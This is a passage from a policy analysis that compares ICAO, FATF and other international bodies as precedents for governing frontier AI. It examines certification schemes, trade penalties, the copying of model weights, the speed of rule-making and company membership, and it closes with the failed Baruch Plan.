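4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that involve AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to them.

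Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of national licence as an example of what the standards could require. One would cover models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a second the companies that train large models, and a third data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. All three licences are aimed at companies, but a national regulator would issue them.

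In a stronger version, a country could get its certificate only after writing the trade bans into its own law. Normally, each government that wants to punish a rule-breaker must find the political will to do it, and each would prefer that the others bear the cost. Here the ban is already law, so a government that wants to keep trading with the rule-breaker has to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that losing one key market could set off a chain of departures.

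They claim several advantages over inspections like the IAEA's. National regulators would examine their own companies, so international staff would learn fewer secrets about how to build frontier models. Governments could cut off trade without waiting for the UN Security Council, to which the IAEA refers violations. The IAIO could also monitor companies directly for countries that cannot afford their own regulator. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) adds that a few major countries could start the system. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) lists another advantage, that no treaty would be needed.

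The protection of secrets is incomplete. To set a sensible limit on training compute, the IAIO would need to know how much developers can now achieve with a given amount of compute, which companies and governments may want to hide. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, though they expect other states would find such a recommendation less persuasive.

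The ICAO model also resembles the IAEA model more than it first appears to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* likewise starts with national regulators and common standards, and would let international auditors into data centres only "in time". The two proposals differ mainly on whether foreign inspectors should ever examine the leading companies. Without such inspections, other countries have to trust each national regulator. That is easier in aviation, where few governments gain anything from unsafe aircraft. A government might well gain from regulating its leading AI company leniently, and Trager and colleagues concede that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation.

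Countries would also have to agree on what a regulator should do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that almost all of the jurisdictions it covers address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI in their rules, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical trigger, so a standard like the proposed compute limit would be new to most of them. Trager and colleagues would let countries choose their own legal methods, which makes agreement easier but leaves the IAIO to judge whether very different systems are equally strict.

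Some of the groundwork exists outside any IAIO. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes indicators for whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international mutual recognition arrangement, whether the country has signed an agreement on AI regulation with another country, and whether it reviews foreign AI services before they enter its market. These arrangements are much looser than ICAO's, but a certification system could build on them.

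### Aircraft and model weights

The trade penalties depend on what a country can stop at its border. The table applies the proposal's logic to four cases in which country A has no certificate and country B does, and shows what B can do about A's products in each.

| What comes from A | What B can do | What B is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft | Refuse it permission to land | Very little |
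| A car with built-in AI | Stop it at customs | A car whose maker hides where the AI came from |
| An AI service that runs on A's servers | Block the service and ban companies from paying for it | Users who disguise their location |
| Model weights that anyone can download | Order websites in B to remove them and ban companies from using them | Copies that people already have or get elsewhere |

A hosted service is the closest to an airline. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, so customers in B have to connect to those servers each time they use the model. If B blocks the connection and the payments, the company loses most of its customers there, even if some get around the block. It then has the same reason as the airline to want a better regulator at home.

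Downloadable weights are different because B has only one chance to block them, when someone in B downloads the file. After that, the person can run the model without any further contact with A. B can still threaten its own companies with penalties for using the model, and a large bank would probably obey, but a criminal who wants it for fraud would not. The developer also loses no sales when B bans weights that it was giving away.

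The proposal works best on model weights that haven't been released. If the developer's own country is certified, its regulator can require a safety evaluation and protection against theft, and can control access to the model. The ban on chip exports also helps, but only by making the next model harder to train. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and say that export controls will have to evolve.

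Certification therefore reaches commercial AI that depends on foreign customers or foreign chips. It has much less influence over weights that are already public, companies that use their best models only internally, and developers who do not need to sell anything. It does not cover military AI, which Trager and colleagues exclude because they think arms control would take longer.

Even for commercial AI, the penalty's effect depends on which country needs the trade more. The FAA can exclude a small country's airlines with little loss to the United States. If the United States failed to qualify for an AI certificate, its trading partners would have to give up many of the best models and most of the best chips, and they might decide the certificate was not worth it.

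### How slow ICAO is

ICAO says that a proposal typically takes about two years to become a standard, though this varies with the subject. Adding the eight months before the standard applies gives 24 + 4 + 4 = 32 months. At the four-month doubling time from the discussion of the IPCC, AI task length would double 32 ÷ 4 = 8 times in that period, growing by a factor of 2⁸ = 256. At the slowest doubling time given there, 6.6 months, it would still grow by a factor of about 29.

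These two years do not include all the preparation. InterPilot (2016), a magazine for airline pilots, warned that an issue may need years of informal work before it is ready for a draft. But ICAO can move reasonably quickly on a large subject. According to Airport Technology, ICAO adopted the standards for its carbon-offsetting scheme less than two years after states agreed to it.

Countries then have to put the standards into practice, and a paper for ICAO's 41st Assembly reported trouble doing so on time. ICAO has been cautious on AI. A paper for the next Assembly, in 2025, suggested studying how the aviation industry was already using AI and what risks this created, which is an early step for a technology that was spreading fast.

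Drones have exposed a weakness in enforcement. *Do You Know What's in Your Skies?* notes that Europe's aviation regulator has developed standards and certificates for drones with national authorities, manufacturers and operators. Worldwide, however, the rules work only as well as each country applies them, and differences in capacity leave loopholes that criminals can exploit. A small drone also resembles downloadable weights in that it can be bought and used without leaving the country, so no foreign regulator gets the chance to refuse it entry.

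The delay matters more for some rules than for others. A limit on training compute can go out of date within 32 months, whereas a requirement that every country have a regulator that can stop a dangerous release would last much longer. National regulators could deal with the details at their own speed. Trager and colleagues want frequent updates and suggest that a private or public-private body could manage them better than a purely intergovernmental one, but they do not say how long an update should take.

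An ICAO member can also act much faster than ICAO, as Britain did over Sharm el Sheikh. ICAO's example therefore includes a quick way to refuse entry but no procedure for changing a standard within weeks. Ho and colleagues' typology, which cites ICAO, also has no function for changing standards that quickly. They could have inherited this omission from ICAO, although they knew that standard-setting was slow.

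### The broader case for an "ICAO for AI"

In November 2026 the case for an "ICAO for AI" drew on the compromise in Chicago as well as on trade penalties. The argument was that governments could separate technical standards, on which they have common interests, from fights over markets. They would negotiate AI safety standards together and leave export controls and access to compute to smaller groups. Companies would benefit too, because differing national rules already raise their costs and the firms that audit AI models lack a benchmark that every country recognises.

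This division seems to remove the penalty Trager and colleagues rely on, since they want to tie market access to safety. Aviation suggests that the division and the penalty can coexist. The American government, not ICAO, decides which airlines may fly to New York, but it can make that decision depend on ICAO's standards. An AI body could likewise stay out of trade disputes while its members used its certificates in their trade policy.

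The case also rests on aviation's safety culture. Pilots, airlines and manufacturers can report mistakes and near misses without fear that a court will use the reports against them, although regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Investigators try to prevent the next accident and leave questions of blame to others. Countries also describe incidents in the same terms, which lets them compare reports. AI companies might be more open about failures under similar rules. The protection would need clear limits, because a company could otherwise report serious negligence early to escape punishment.

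Incident reporting is one of aviation's best-known practices, yet none of Ho and colleagues' eight functions is to collect reports of AI accidents or investigate them. They seem to have dropped this function, and a list that copied aviation more closely would have been longer. LawAI's review does include a proposal for a global database of AI incidents, but the researchers who proposed it were comparing their institution to the IPCC, so people can think of the idea without the aviation example.

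### Whether this overlooks companies

Trager and colleagues discuss companies at length in the proposal built most directly on ICAO, which suggests that ICAO's state-only membership did not make authors overlook them. They would have companies licensed, consulted on standards and, where a government asks, monitored directly. They also consider making the IAIO a public-private partnership, with people from outside government on its board. ICAO itself is less closed than its membership rule suggests. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the groups that review its standards are generally made up of experts from both states and industry, so companies' experts can shape a standard even though only governments vote on it.

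It also makes sense to go through governments because they can revoke a company's licence, fine it or prosecute its managers. An international body with companies as full members would still need governments to do these things. Governments other than the company's own can be involved too. Trager and colleagues note that large technology companies changed their privacy policies to keep access to the European market after the EU adopted its data protection law in 2016.

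Governing companies through states is therefore a deliberate choice, and it mostly works for companies that want to sell abroad. It works least well when a government protects its own leading company and other countries cannot do without what that company sells. Giving AI companies a vote in an international body would not solve this problem, because the body would still depend on the same government to enforce its decisions.

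## FATF: rules for something that is not physical

FATF deals with money, most of which exists only as entries in bank records and can cross a border in seconds, unlike the aircraft ICAO deals with, which a country can see and turn away. This makes FATF the hardest of the five bodies to reconcile with the charge that typologies overlook intangible things because their precedents were built for physical ones.

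### How FATF works

FATF tells governments what to demand of the banks and other firms that money passes through, rather than trying to count the world's money or find the criminal part of it. Under its standards, the 40 Recommendations, governments should, among other things, make money laundering a crime and require banks to check who their customers are, look more closely at risky ones and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not legally binding, but governments write them into national law, and national regulators punish the banks that break it. In a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse put the fines for such failures at close to $2 billion in 2021.

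Officials from other countries then evaluate each government. They grade its laws on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant" and separately judge how well the system works in practice. Follow-up reports record what the government has fixed. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), the current round of evaluations began in late 2025, will last nearly six years, and puts more weight on results than earlier rounds did.

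A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for public listing. It gets some time to improve, and FATF lists it if it does too little. There are two lists:

- The "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses within an agreed time, as FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) explains.
- The "black list" names countries with more serious failings. FATF asks all governments to have their banks take extra care with these countries and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures. Morse said in her talk that only Iran and North Korea had ever faced countermeasures.

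### Who belongs to FATF

Fifteen countries and the European Commission founded FATF. After Indonesia joined in 2023, FATF had 40 members: 38 countries and territories, the Commission, and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Its membership is therefore not strictly limited to states, but both regional organisations represent groups of governments, so this exception does not give companies a seat. FATF consults banks, but they have no vote on the rules they carry out.

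Most governments have no vote in FATF. They belong instead to one of nine regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards. Together with FATF's own members, they form a network of 205 jurisdictions. Morse called this a very unequal system, and said that early on FATF pressured countries to comply with standards they had no part in writing.

### Whether listing changes what governments do

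The number of countries with strong laws against financing terrorism rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 about six years later. FATF published the first of its current lists in February 2010, and Morse thinks the lists explain much of the increase.

She explains this by what she calls market enforcement, which works through banks. Banks have to decide which customers are risky, and a customer's country is one of the easiest things to check. When FATF lists a country, foreign banks examine payments to and from it more closely, so those payments become slower and more expensive, and some banks stop doing business there. Local banks then lobby their own government to get the country off the list, much as an airline might lobby for more safety inspectors.

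The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since governments could also have copied one another or responded to direct American pressure. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, concludes that listing led international banks to move resources away and significantly increased the number of states with such laws. The process differed in two cases from her talk. In the Philippines, the grey list had little effect at first, and foreign bank lending fell sharply only after FATF threatened a more severe listing. Turkey, a FATF member, changed its law partly because FATF threatened to suspend it. This pressure came from other governments, and an AI body could copy it only if countries valued their membership.

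Lagarda and Verastegui tested the first link in the chain, whether listing a country affects the money flowing in and out of it. This is difficult because banks can see a bad evaluation coming and may pull back before FATF publishes its decision, so they used two methods. They estimated what the flows would have been around the listing date had FATF not listed the country, and compared that with the actual flows. They also looked for a sudden jump in flows at the moment of publication.

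With the first method, inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $10 billion a quarter would lose $130 million to $260 million in inflows. The second method gave a similar drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Effects on outflows were smaller and less certain. When FATF removed a country from the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

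Other researchers have reached very different figures. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) cites a 2021 IMF paper that put the average fall in capital inflows at 7.6% of GDP. Kudrle, whose work Lagarda and Verastegui review, found little systematic effect on 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007. Lagarda and Verastegui also point out that the estimates depend on which countries researchers include and how they define listing. It is reasonable to believe that listing often hurts, but nobody knows by how much. The threat of listing could still work if governments overestimate the damage.

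Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. The United States and China lead in frontier AI, and the threat of being listed might not worry either of them, even if it worries small economies.

### Laws on paper

FATF is better at getting governments to pass laws than at getting those laws applied. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet in field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers properly, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

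The same gap exists for terrorist financing. Morse said that practically every country now has a strong law against it, but according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*, FATF found in 2025 that nearly 70% of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting terrorist financing. The studies of listing also don't show that it reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say explicitly that their results concern pressure on governments and banks, not the amount of crime.

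An AI body that graded countries could easily have the same problem. Evaluators need no more than a day to read a law that requires safety tests, but much longer to find out whether a regulator would notice a badly run test. FATF at least grades a country's laws and their effectiveness separately, and any body that certifies countries for AI would need to do the same.

### Virtual assets as a test of speed

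Bitcoin gives a rare chance to measure how fast FATF responds to a new technology. FATF calls Bitcoin and similar digital tokens "virtual assets" and covers them in Recommendation 15. The compliance figures come from its seventh progress report on virtual assets (FATF, 2026).

| Date | Event | Time since Bitcoin's launch |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Bitcoin starts running | – |
| June 2015 | FATF issues its first guidance on virtual currencies | 6 years |
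| October 2018 | FATF extends Recommendation 15 to virtual assets and the firms that handle them | Almost 10 years |
| June 2019 | FATF adopts a note setting out the detailed requirements | 10 years |
| April 2026 | 52 of 149 assessed jurisdictions are compliant or largely compliant | 17 years |

Only one of those 52 is fully compliant. Another 64 jurisdictions are partially compliant and 33 are non-compliant. The share of jurisdictions that pass was 24% in 2022 and is 35% now, though the two figures cover different sets of countries because FATF had assessed only 54 by 2022.

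These grades cover a country's laws and rules, and practice again lags behind. In a survey FATF ran in 2026, 83% of respondents said they had passed a law for the "Travel Rule", which requires firms to send the names of the payer and the recipient along with a transfer. Almost half of the countries with such a law had never taken supervisory or enforcement action under it. FATF did not verify the governments' answers.

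Some governments have banned the business instead. The share of respondents with a full or partial ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. FATF allows bans but warns that they are hard to enforce unless authorities look for people who break them.

FATF took almost ten years to decide that its rules should cover virtual assets, then only eight months to get from the amended recommendation to the detailed requirements. Seven and a half years after the decision, about two thirds of the assessed countries still fall short. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, AI task length grows by a factor of 4 in eight months, compared with a factor of 256 in the time a typical ICAO standard takes. The eight months exclude any preparation before October 2018, so this comparison somewhat overstates FATF's speed. Still, FATF can change a rule fairly quickly once its members agree, partly because no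 parliament has to ratify a recommendation.

Ho and colleagues' typology has no function for revising rules at short notice. FATF, one of the precedents they cite, revised its rules fairly quickly, though not within weeks, so it can't account for the whole gap.

For AI, slow adoption is probably the more worrying delay. If an international body wrote a good rule about AI models tomorrow and countries adopted it at the pace of Recommendation 15, most would still not have it in 2033.

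Rules for AI might go better for two reasons. Bitcoin was a curiosity for its first few years, so FATF had little reason to hurry, whereas governments were already discussing frontier AI at summits in 2023. Money laundering rules also need to cover almost every country, because criminals can move their money to the country with the weakest rules, but rules on training frontier models would initially need to cover only the few countries where companies can train them.

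In another way, delay matters more for AI rules than for money-laundering rules. Criminals have to keep moving money, so a rule adopted ten years late can still catch new transfers, but a rule on protecting model weights does nothing about a model that leaked before the rule took effect.

### Why money is easier to follow than model weights

FATF shows that governments can regulate something intangible. But sending money reduces the sender's balance, while copying a model leaves the original owner's copy intact. This difference matters more than whether either is physical. If Ana sends Ben $100, her balance falls by $100 and his rises by $100, so the inspector's equation from the discussion of the IAEA works here too: opening balance, plus receipts, minus payments, equals closing balance. It also works for Bitcoin, which was designed to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

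FATF therefore offers no answer to copying, but it does offer a way to govern without a worldwide count, by giving duties to intermediary firms. For AI, rules could require cloud companies that rent out chips to check who is renting a very large amount of computing power, and websites that host models to report uploads that look like stolen models.

Virtual assets also show where this method stops working. People can keep coins in "unhosted wallets", which they control themselves, and send them to one another with no firm in between. In "decentralised finance" services, software carries out trades or loans. FATF applies its standards to such a service if somebody controls it, even if that person is hard to identify. It says that truly decentralised services fall outside the standards because governments cannot readily apply the standards to them. It also says that these services need other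 safeguards.

In practice, governments have brought very few of these services under supervision. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's questions on the subject, 44 said their safeguards covered decentralised finance, four required such services to get a licence or register, and two had licensed or registered one.

A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer is in much the same position as the owner of an unhosted wallet. But the person with the model may never need anyone else's services again, while the wallet's owner will usually want ordinary money at some point and must then deal with an exchange or a bank, which gives the authorities another chance to intervene.

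### Two lessons from the same body

Ho and colleagues use FATF mainly as an example of monitoring, but they also cite it for setting standards and helping countries apply them. They observe that many countries outside FATF adopt its standards because they think doing so is in their own interest. Morse's account, however, suggests that many of those countries adopted the standards to avoid a penalty.

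Ho and colleagues cite FATF but leave out the part most relevant to intangible things, its method of giving duties to the firms they pass through. None of the typology's eight functions is to do this for models and computing power, although an organisation that sets standards could include such duties. By the definitions used here, this is closer to a dropped function than to an inherited omission, because FATF had the method and the typology does not list it. Precedent bias cannot explain that, and a likelier reason is that Ho and colleagues were describing what an international body would do to governments, while FATF leaves the banks to national regulators.

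In an October 2026 IPS Journal article, a former OECD chief of staff and G20 negotiator instead draws a lesson about speed. The author recalls that when crises broke out, governments decided what a new body needed to do and set it up, without waiting for the perfect institutional fit. The examples are the International Energy Agency, created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, FATF in 1989 and, more recently, an OECD framework for tackling corporate tax avoidance. The author wants governments to take the same approach to AI, and supports a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an international agency to oversee frontier AI. The author would also add compulsory risk registries and an emergency mechanism, so citing FATF evidently did not limit the recommendations to what FATF does.

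Three examples cannot show how often governments manage this, because the article does not count the crises after which they created nothing. FATF also became powerful only long after it was founded in 1989. It began blacklisting countries in 2000, and its present system of lists dates from 2010. The article itself identifies an obstacle that FATF's founders did not face to the same degree. International banking committees work because each country sends an official with roughly the same job, but few countries have an AI ministry that could send one.

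## What the five bodies share, and what other precedents would add

Governments built at least one of the five favourite precedents, FATF, to deal with something other than physical things. The table checks each body against the three alleged blind spots. Its entries are based on the bodies' own rules and records, and no published study appears to make the same comparison.

| Body | Things that cannot be counted | Change within months | Actors that are not states |
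|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors count nuclear material; advisers also help prevent theft | Inspection powers grew over four decades; a separate treaty covers sudden accidents | Only governments are members |
| IPCC | Assesses published research, which anyone can copy | Six to seven years for a full assessment, about two for a special report | Only governments are members; experts from industry can write and review |
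| CERN | Publishes its results for others to copy | Machines run for decades | Only governments vote; companies can make gifts |
| ICAO | Deals with aircraft, which a country can see and turn away | About 32 months for a typical standard; a member can stop flights at once | Only governments vote; industry experts help with standards |
| FATF | Deals with money, which leaves one account when it enters another | Eight months to write detailed rules on virtual assets, after almost ten years without any | Governments and two regional organisations vote; banks carry out the rules |

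The only blind spot all five bodies clearly share concerns membership. Companies' experts take part in some of the work, but companies have no vote in any of the five.

None of the five bodies has had to control something dangerous that anyone can copy. The usual criticism of these precedents is too broad, because the IPCC and CERN do handle information, which can be copied. Copying causes them no trouble because they want their findings to spread.

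On speed, the main work of each body takes years, but the IAEA, ICAO and FATF each have something quicker alongside it.

### How the typologies treat the same three points

The next table grades the typologies on copying, speed and companies, using the scale introduced earlier. To get the top grade for copying, a typology needs a function or a type of institution to find or limit copies of a model. For speed, it needs one to notice or respond to sudden changes, and for companies, one that gives AI developers votes or direct duties.

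| Typology | Copying | Speed | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Named as a difficulty | Named as a difficulty | Named as a difficulty |
| Maas and Villalobos | Named as a difficulty | Given a function | Named as a difficulty |
| Klein and Patrick | Named as a difficulty | Given a function | Named as a difficulty |

No entry is "absent", so none of the three typologies shows the simplest form of precedent bias. But a reader could dispute several of the grades.

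When Ho and colleagues discuss copying, they treat it as a security problem for the institutions they propose. For example, they would restrict the movement of the Frontier AI Collaborative's weights, but they give nobody the task of dealing with weights that leak from a company. A generous reader would still give them the top grade on copying, because their input-control function covers models.

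Maas and Villalobos list two proposals for handling dangerous models after release, one to censor uploads and one to trace those responsible. These are individual entries, and the enforcement model that could cover them involves tracking "key resources, materials, or stocks", which suits things that stay where they are. Klein and Patrick describe a collective-security function broad enough to include leaked models, but they raise the ease of copying mainly as a reason to doubt the nuclear comparison.

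Maas and Villalobos earn the top grade on speed with their model for emergency response, which includes early warning. Klein and Patrick earn it with a "horizon-scanning function" that would alert countries to new dangers in real time. They would also have a scientific body keep a register of advances in civilian AI up to date between its assessments. Both typologies provide for noticing change, but neither makes rewriting a rule within weeks a separate function, so a strict reader would lower both grades.

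Klein and Patrick come closest to the top grade on companies. They say some institutions will need technology companies as formal members alongside governments. But they leave open how much representation companies should get, and they note that governments may want the final say over a scientific panel whose findings will inform regulation. Maas and Villalobos define an international institution in three ways, all based on states, yet they include proposals in which companies would have duties or a right to appeal. Ho and colleagues make the Collaborative a public-private partnership but do not say whether companies would vote in it.

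The two typologies with the top grade for speed both cite the Financial Stability Board, and Ho and colleagues do not. This is only weak evidence of precedent bias, because there are just three typologies and one of the two that cite the Board, by Klein and Patrick, drew on the other, by Maas and Villalobos.

Ho and colleagues' four institutional models provide another test of whether precedents determine membership. Two of the four match their precedents on whether companies can join, which is no better than chance. The Commission on Frontier AI is intergovernmental, like the IPCC, and the Collaborative is open to companies, as are two of its precedents, Gavi and the Global Fund. But the Governance Organization could include companies although the IAEA, ICAO and FATF do not, and the AI Safety Project would include them although CERN does not.

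### Tasks that the precedents perform but the typology leaves out

Ho and colleagues list neither emergency response nor dispute settlement among their eight functions, although their precedents already perform both. The limits of those precedents therefore cannot explain these gaps. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a country to warn others quickly about an accident whose radiation could reach them. ICAO's Council can decide disputes between states, and Klein and Patrick note that a state that fails to comply can lose its vote.

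| Task that none of the eight functions names | Does a body they cite perform it? | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Warning other countries of an accident | Yes, the IAEA | Dropped function |
| Deciding disputes between states | Yes, ICAO | Dropped function |
| Collecting reports of accidents | Yes, under ICAO's standards | Dropped function |
| Giving duties to intermediary firms | Yes, through FATF's standards | Dropped function |
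| Tracing copies of stolen weights | No | Possible inherited omission |
| Changing a standard within weeks | No | Possible inherited omission |

The table leaves out votes for companies because they are a matter of membership. Their omission would not be inherited from the precedents either, because Ho and colleagues cite Gavi and the Global Fund, which both have business representatives on their boards.

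Functions that a precedent has but a typology omits are evidence against simple inheritance, since an author who merely copied the IAEA would have copied the accident treaty too. But these omissions are consistent with authors reading their precedents selectively. An author who knows the IAEA mainly for its inspectors might borrow the inspections and never learn about the accident treaty. The IAEA would still have narrowed her list, but through its reputation rather than through the functions it lacks.

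A missing task can be blamed on inheritance if the precedent lacks it and on selective reading if the precedent has it, so the two accounts together can explain any gap. Selective reading is a useful idea only if it predicts which tasks authors will leave out. The obvious prediction is that they will keep well-known tasks and omit obscure ones. Ho and colleagues do not fit this prediction well, because they cite the IAEA's fuel bank and CERN's licensing of inventions, which few people know about, but leave out aviation's well-known system of accident reporting.

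Their footnotes suggest another explanation. One lists monitoring after release, to "identify and respond to unforeseen risks", among the safety measures developers could adopt. Another lists accident response among the subjects the AI Safety Project could research. Ho and colleagues had evidently thought about accidents but treated responding to them as a job for developers and a topic for researchers. They may not have seen a need for an international body to respond.

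Maas and Villalobos do include emergency response, but they list only two proposals under it: Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board, and Pauwels's Global Foresight Observatory, which would help countries prepare for the effects of new technologies. Maas and Villalobos also raise a possible objection, that an international body might be far too slow to counter a dangerous system already in use.

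Early warning is a more common idea than two proposals suggest, because Maas and Villalobos classify similar proposals under other models. Gutierrez proposes alerts like Interpol's "red notices", and Sepasspour proposes a safety unit inspired partly by an early-warning system for food. Chesterman models his agency on the IAEA and keeps its role of giving early notice of emergencies.

Maas and Villalobos also leave out dispute settlement, but they do so openly. They name the World Trade Organization as a leading example of coordination, then put its appeals body on their list of institutions that AI scholars rarely propose. That list also includes the International Court of Justice and the tribunal for the law of the sea. One exception is Nemitz, who wants an AI treaty with its own international court.

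### What less familiar precedents would add

If the choice of precedents narrows typologies, different precedents should suggest different tasks. Five candidates bear directly on the three blind spots.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives companies a vote. Each of its 187 members sends four delegates to the annual conference, two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Adopting a labour convention takes two thirds of the votes cast, or 499 of 748 if every delegate votes. Governments have only 374 votes, but governments and workers together have 561, so they can adopt a convention without the employers. In an AI body with the same rules, companies would therefore have influence but could not veto a decision on their own.

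The ILO's seats would be hard to reproduce in an AI body, however. Every country has employers, but very few have a company that builds frontier AI. If each country sent one delegate for its AI industry, most would represent firms that only use it. ILO conventions also bind only the countries that ratify them, so employers vote on the rules but owe duties only under national law. This arrangement wouldn't help with copying or speed either.

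The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, puts governments in the advisory role, through a committee of 179 countries. It also binds companies directly, because a firm that wants to register names in the main domains, such as .com, needs a contract with ICANN. None of the five favourite bodies binds companies directly, and ICANN does so for domain names, which are not physical.

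ICANN's power depends on a central directory, because an internet address that is not listed there does not work for most people. Model weights work on any suitable computer, whether or not they appear in a register. A body like ICANN could therefore bind AI developers only if it controlled something they needed, such as access to large cloud services.

The Biological Weapons Convention deals with the closest physical equivalent of copying. Germs multiply, so somebody who steals a tiny sample can grow a large stock, and the laboratory may never notice the loss. The convention bans biological weapons but has no body to verify the ban, and Ho and colleagues cite it as a case in which talks on verification failed. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Maas and Villalobos suggest looking at the convention's small support unit, but the treaty's main lesson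 for AI is that states can agree to ban something that multiplies without having any way to check that others comply.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit private factories that make ordinary chemicals. The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers any toxic chemical made or kept for a forbidden purpose, including those invented after the treaty was written. An AI treaty could likewise ban training a model for certain purposes instead of setting a compute limit that would soon be out of date. However, inspectors can measure compute more easily than they can judge a developer's purpose. The OPCW also gives companies no vote, and its methods for checking chemical stocks would not work on files.

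The World Health Organization (WHO) would add a precedent for responding quickly. Its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" on the advice of an expert committee, and did so for Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, about a month after the first reports from Wuhan. WHO can also act on information from sources other than governments, and a similar AI body could take reports from companies and independent researchers. But a declaration mostly leads to recommendations, which governments can ignore. A declaration about an AI accident would also come too late if the developer kept the accident secret.

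These examples show that working precedents exist for company votes, direct duties, quick alarms and rules that last. The ILO, founded in 1919, is older than all five favourites, so authors could have cited it from the start. On speed and membership, then, the problem is mostly which precedents authors choose. Some specialists already look beyond these five. Hatz reports that works on limiting military AI draw on the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

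None of these bodies, however, can find or recall copies of a file. The nearest precedent may be the Christchurch Call, which France and New Zealand launched in 2019 after a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques. Governments and technology companies agreed to work together against terrorist content online. Companies share digital fingerprints of known videos so that other sites can block them. Websites that host AI models could likewise share fingerprints of stolen weights. A thief could defeat a simple fingerprint by altering the file slightly, and blocking uploads would not affect private copies. Coordinating this sharing would still be a useful task for an international body. Maas and Villalobos mention the Christchurch Call, but only as an example of a coalition that could negotiate an AI treaty.

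### Failed institutions and the Baruch Plan

All five favourites survived, which may be another source of bias. Suppose governments tried ten times to set up an international inspectorate and succeeded twice. An author who looked only at the two successes would think the task much easier than it is. She might also credit their success to a feature that the eight failures had too.

Writers on AI do, however, consider failures as well as successes. Ho and colleagues cite the Atomic Development Authority, which never came into being. Maas and Villalobos cite it too, along with failed proposals to put military aviation under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the most detailed study of a failure to draw lessons for AI, examines attempts to control nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951. Dafoe also co-wrote Ho and colleagues' typology,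 so at least one of its eleven co-authors had studied a failed plan closely.

A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed the Atomic Development Authority in a report completed for the US State Department in March 1946. The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it wanted a UN body to own all the uranium and other raw material for bombs and to be the only organisation that could carry out dangerous nuclear work. Countries could still run power plants. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries, so that if it collapsed, no single country would be left with all of them.

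Bernard Baruch, the American representative, changed the plan before he presented it to the UN in June 1946. The original report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to give up anything comparable.

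The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, under which countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any. In the vote that December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials believed that their monopoly would last for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to what it saw as a grave military risk. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Because this is a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe advise learning more from the decisions along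 the way than from the outcome.

The Baruch Plan reveals problems that are harder to see in the successful bodies. One is the order in which states make concessions. Under the plan, the United States could have learned Soviet secrets in the first stage and then withdrawn. A typology of functions has no obvious place for this problem, because sequence is not a function, but the same problem could ruin an AI agreement that required one country to open its data centres first.

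Another is a technical mistake by the Acheson-Lilienthal committee, which believed the authority could treat nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe say this is not possible. A plan to share AI models freely because they have built-in safety features could rest on a similar mistake, since users can often remove those features.

Studying this failure also helped Zaidi and Dafoe see how AI differs from the nuclear case. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and nuclear activity is easier to verify. But they list rapid scientific progress as a similarity. Studying a failed precedent can therefore help authors notice the problems of companies and verification, though this one did not supply a solution to either, since the Atomic Development Authority would have been a body of states controlling physical material,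 much like the IAEA.

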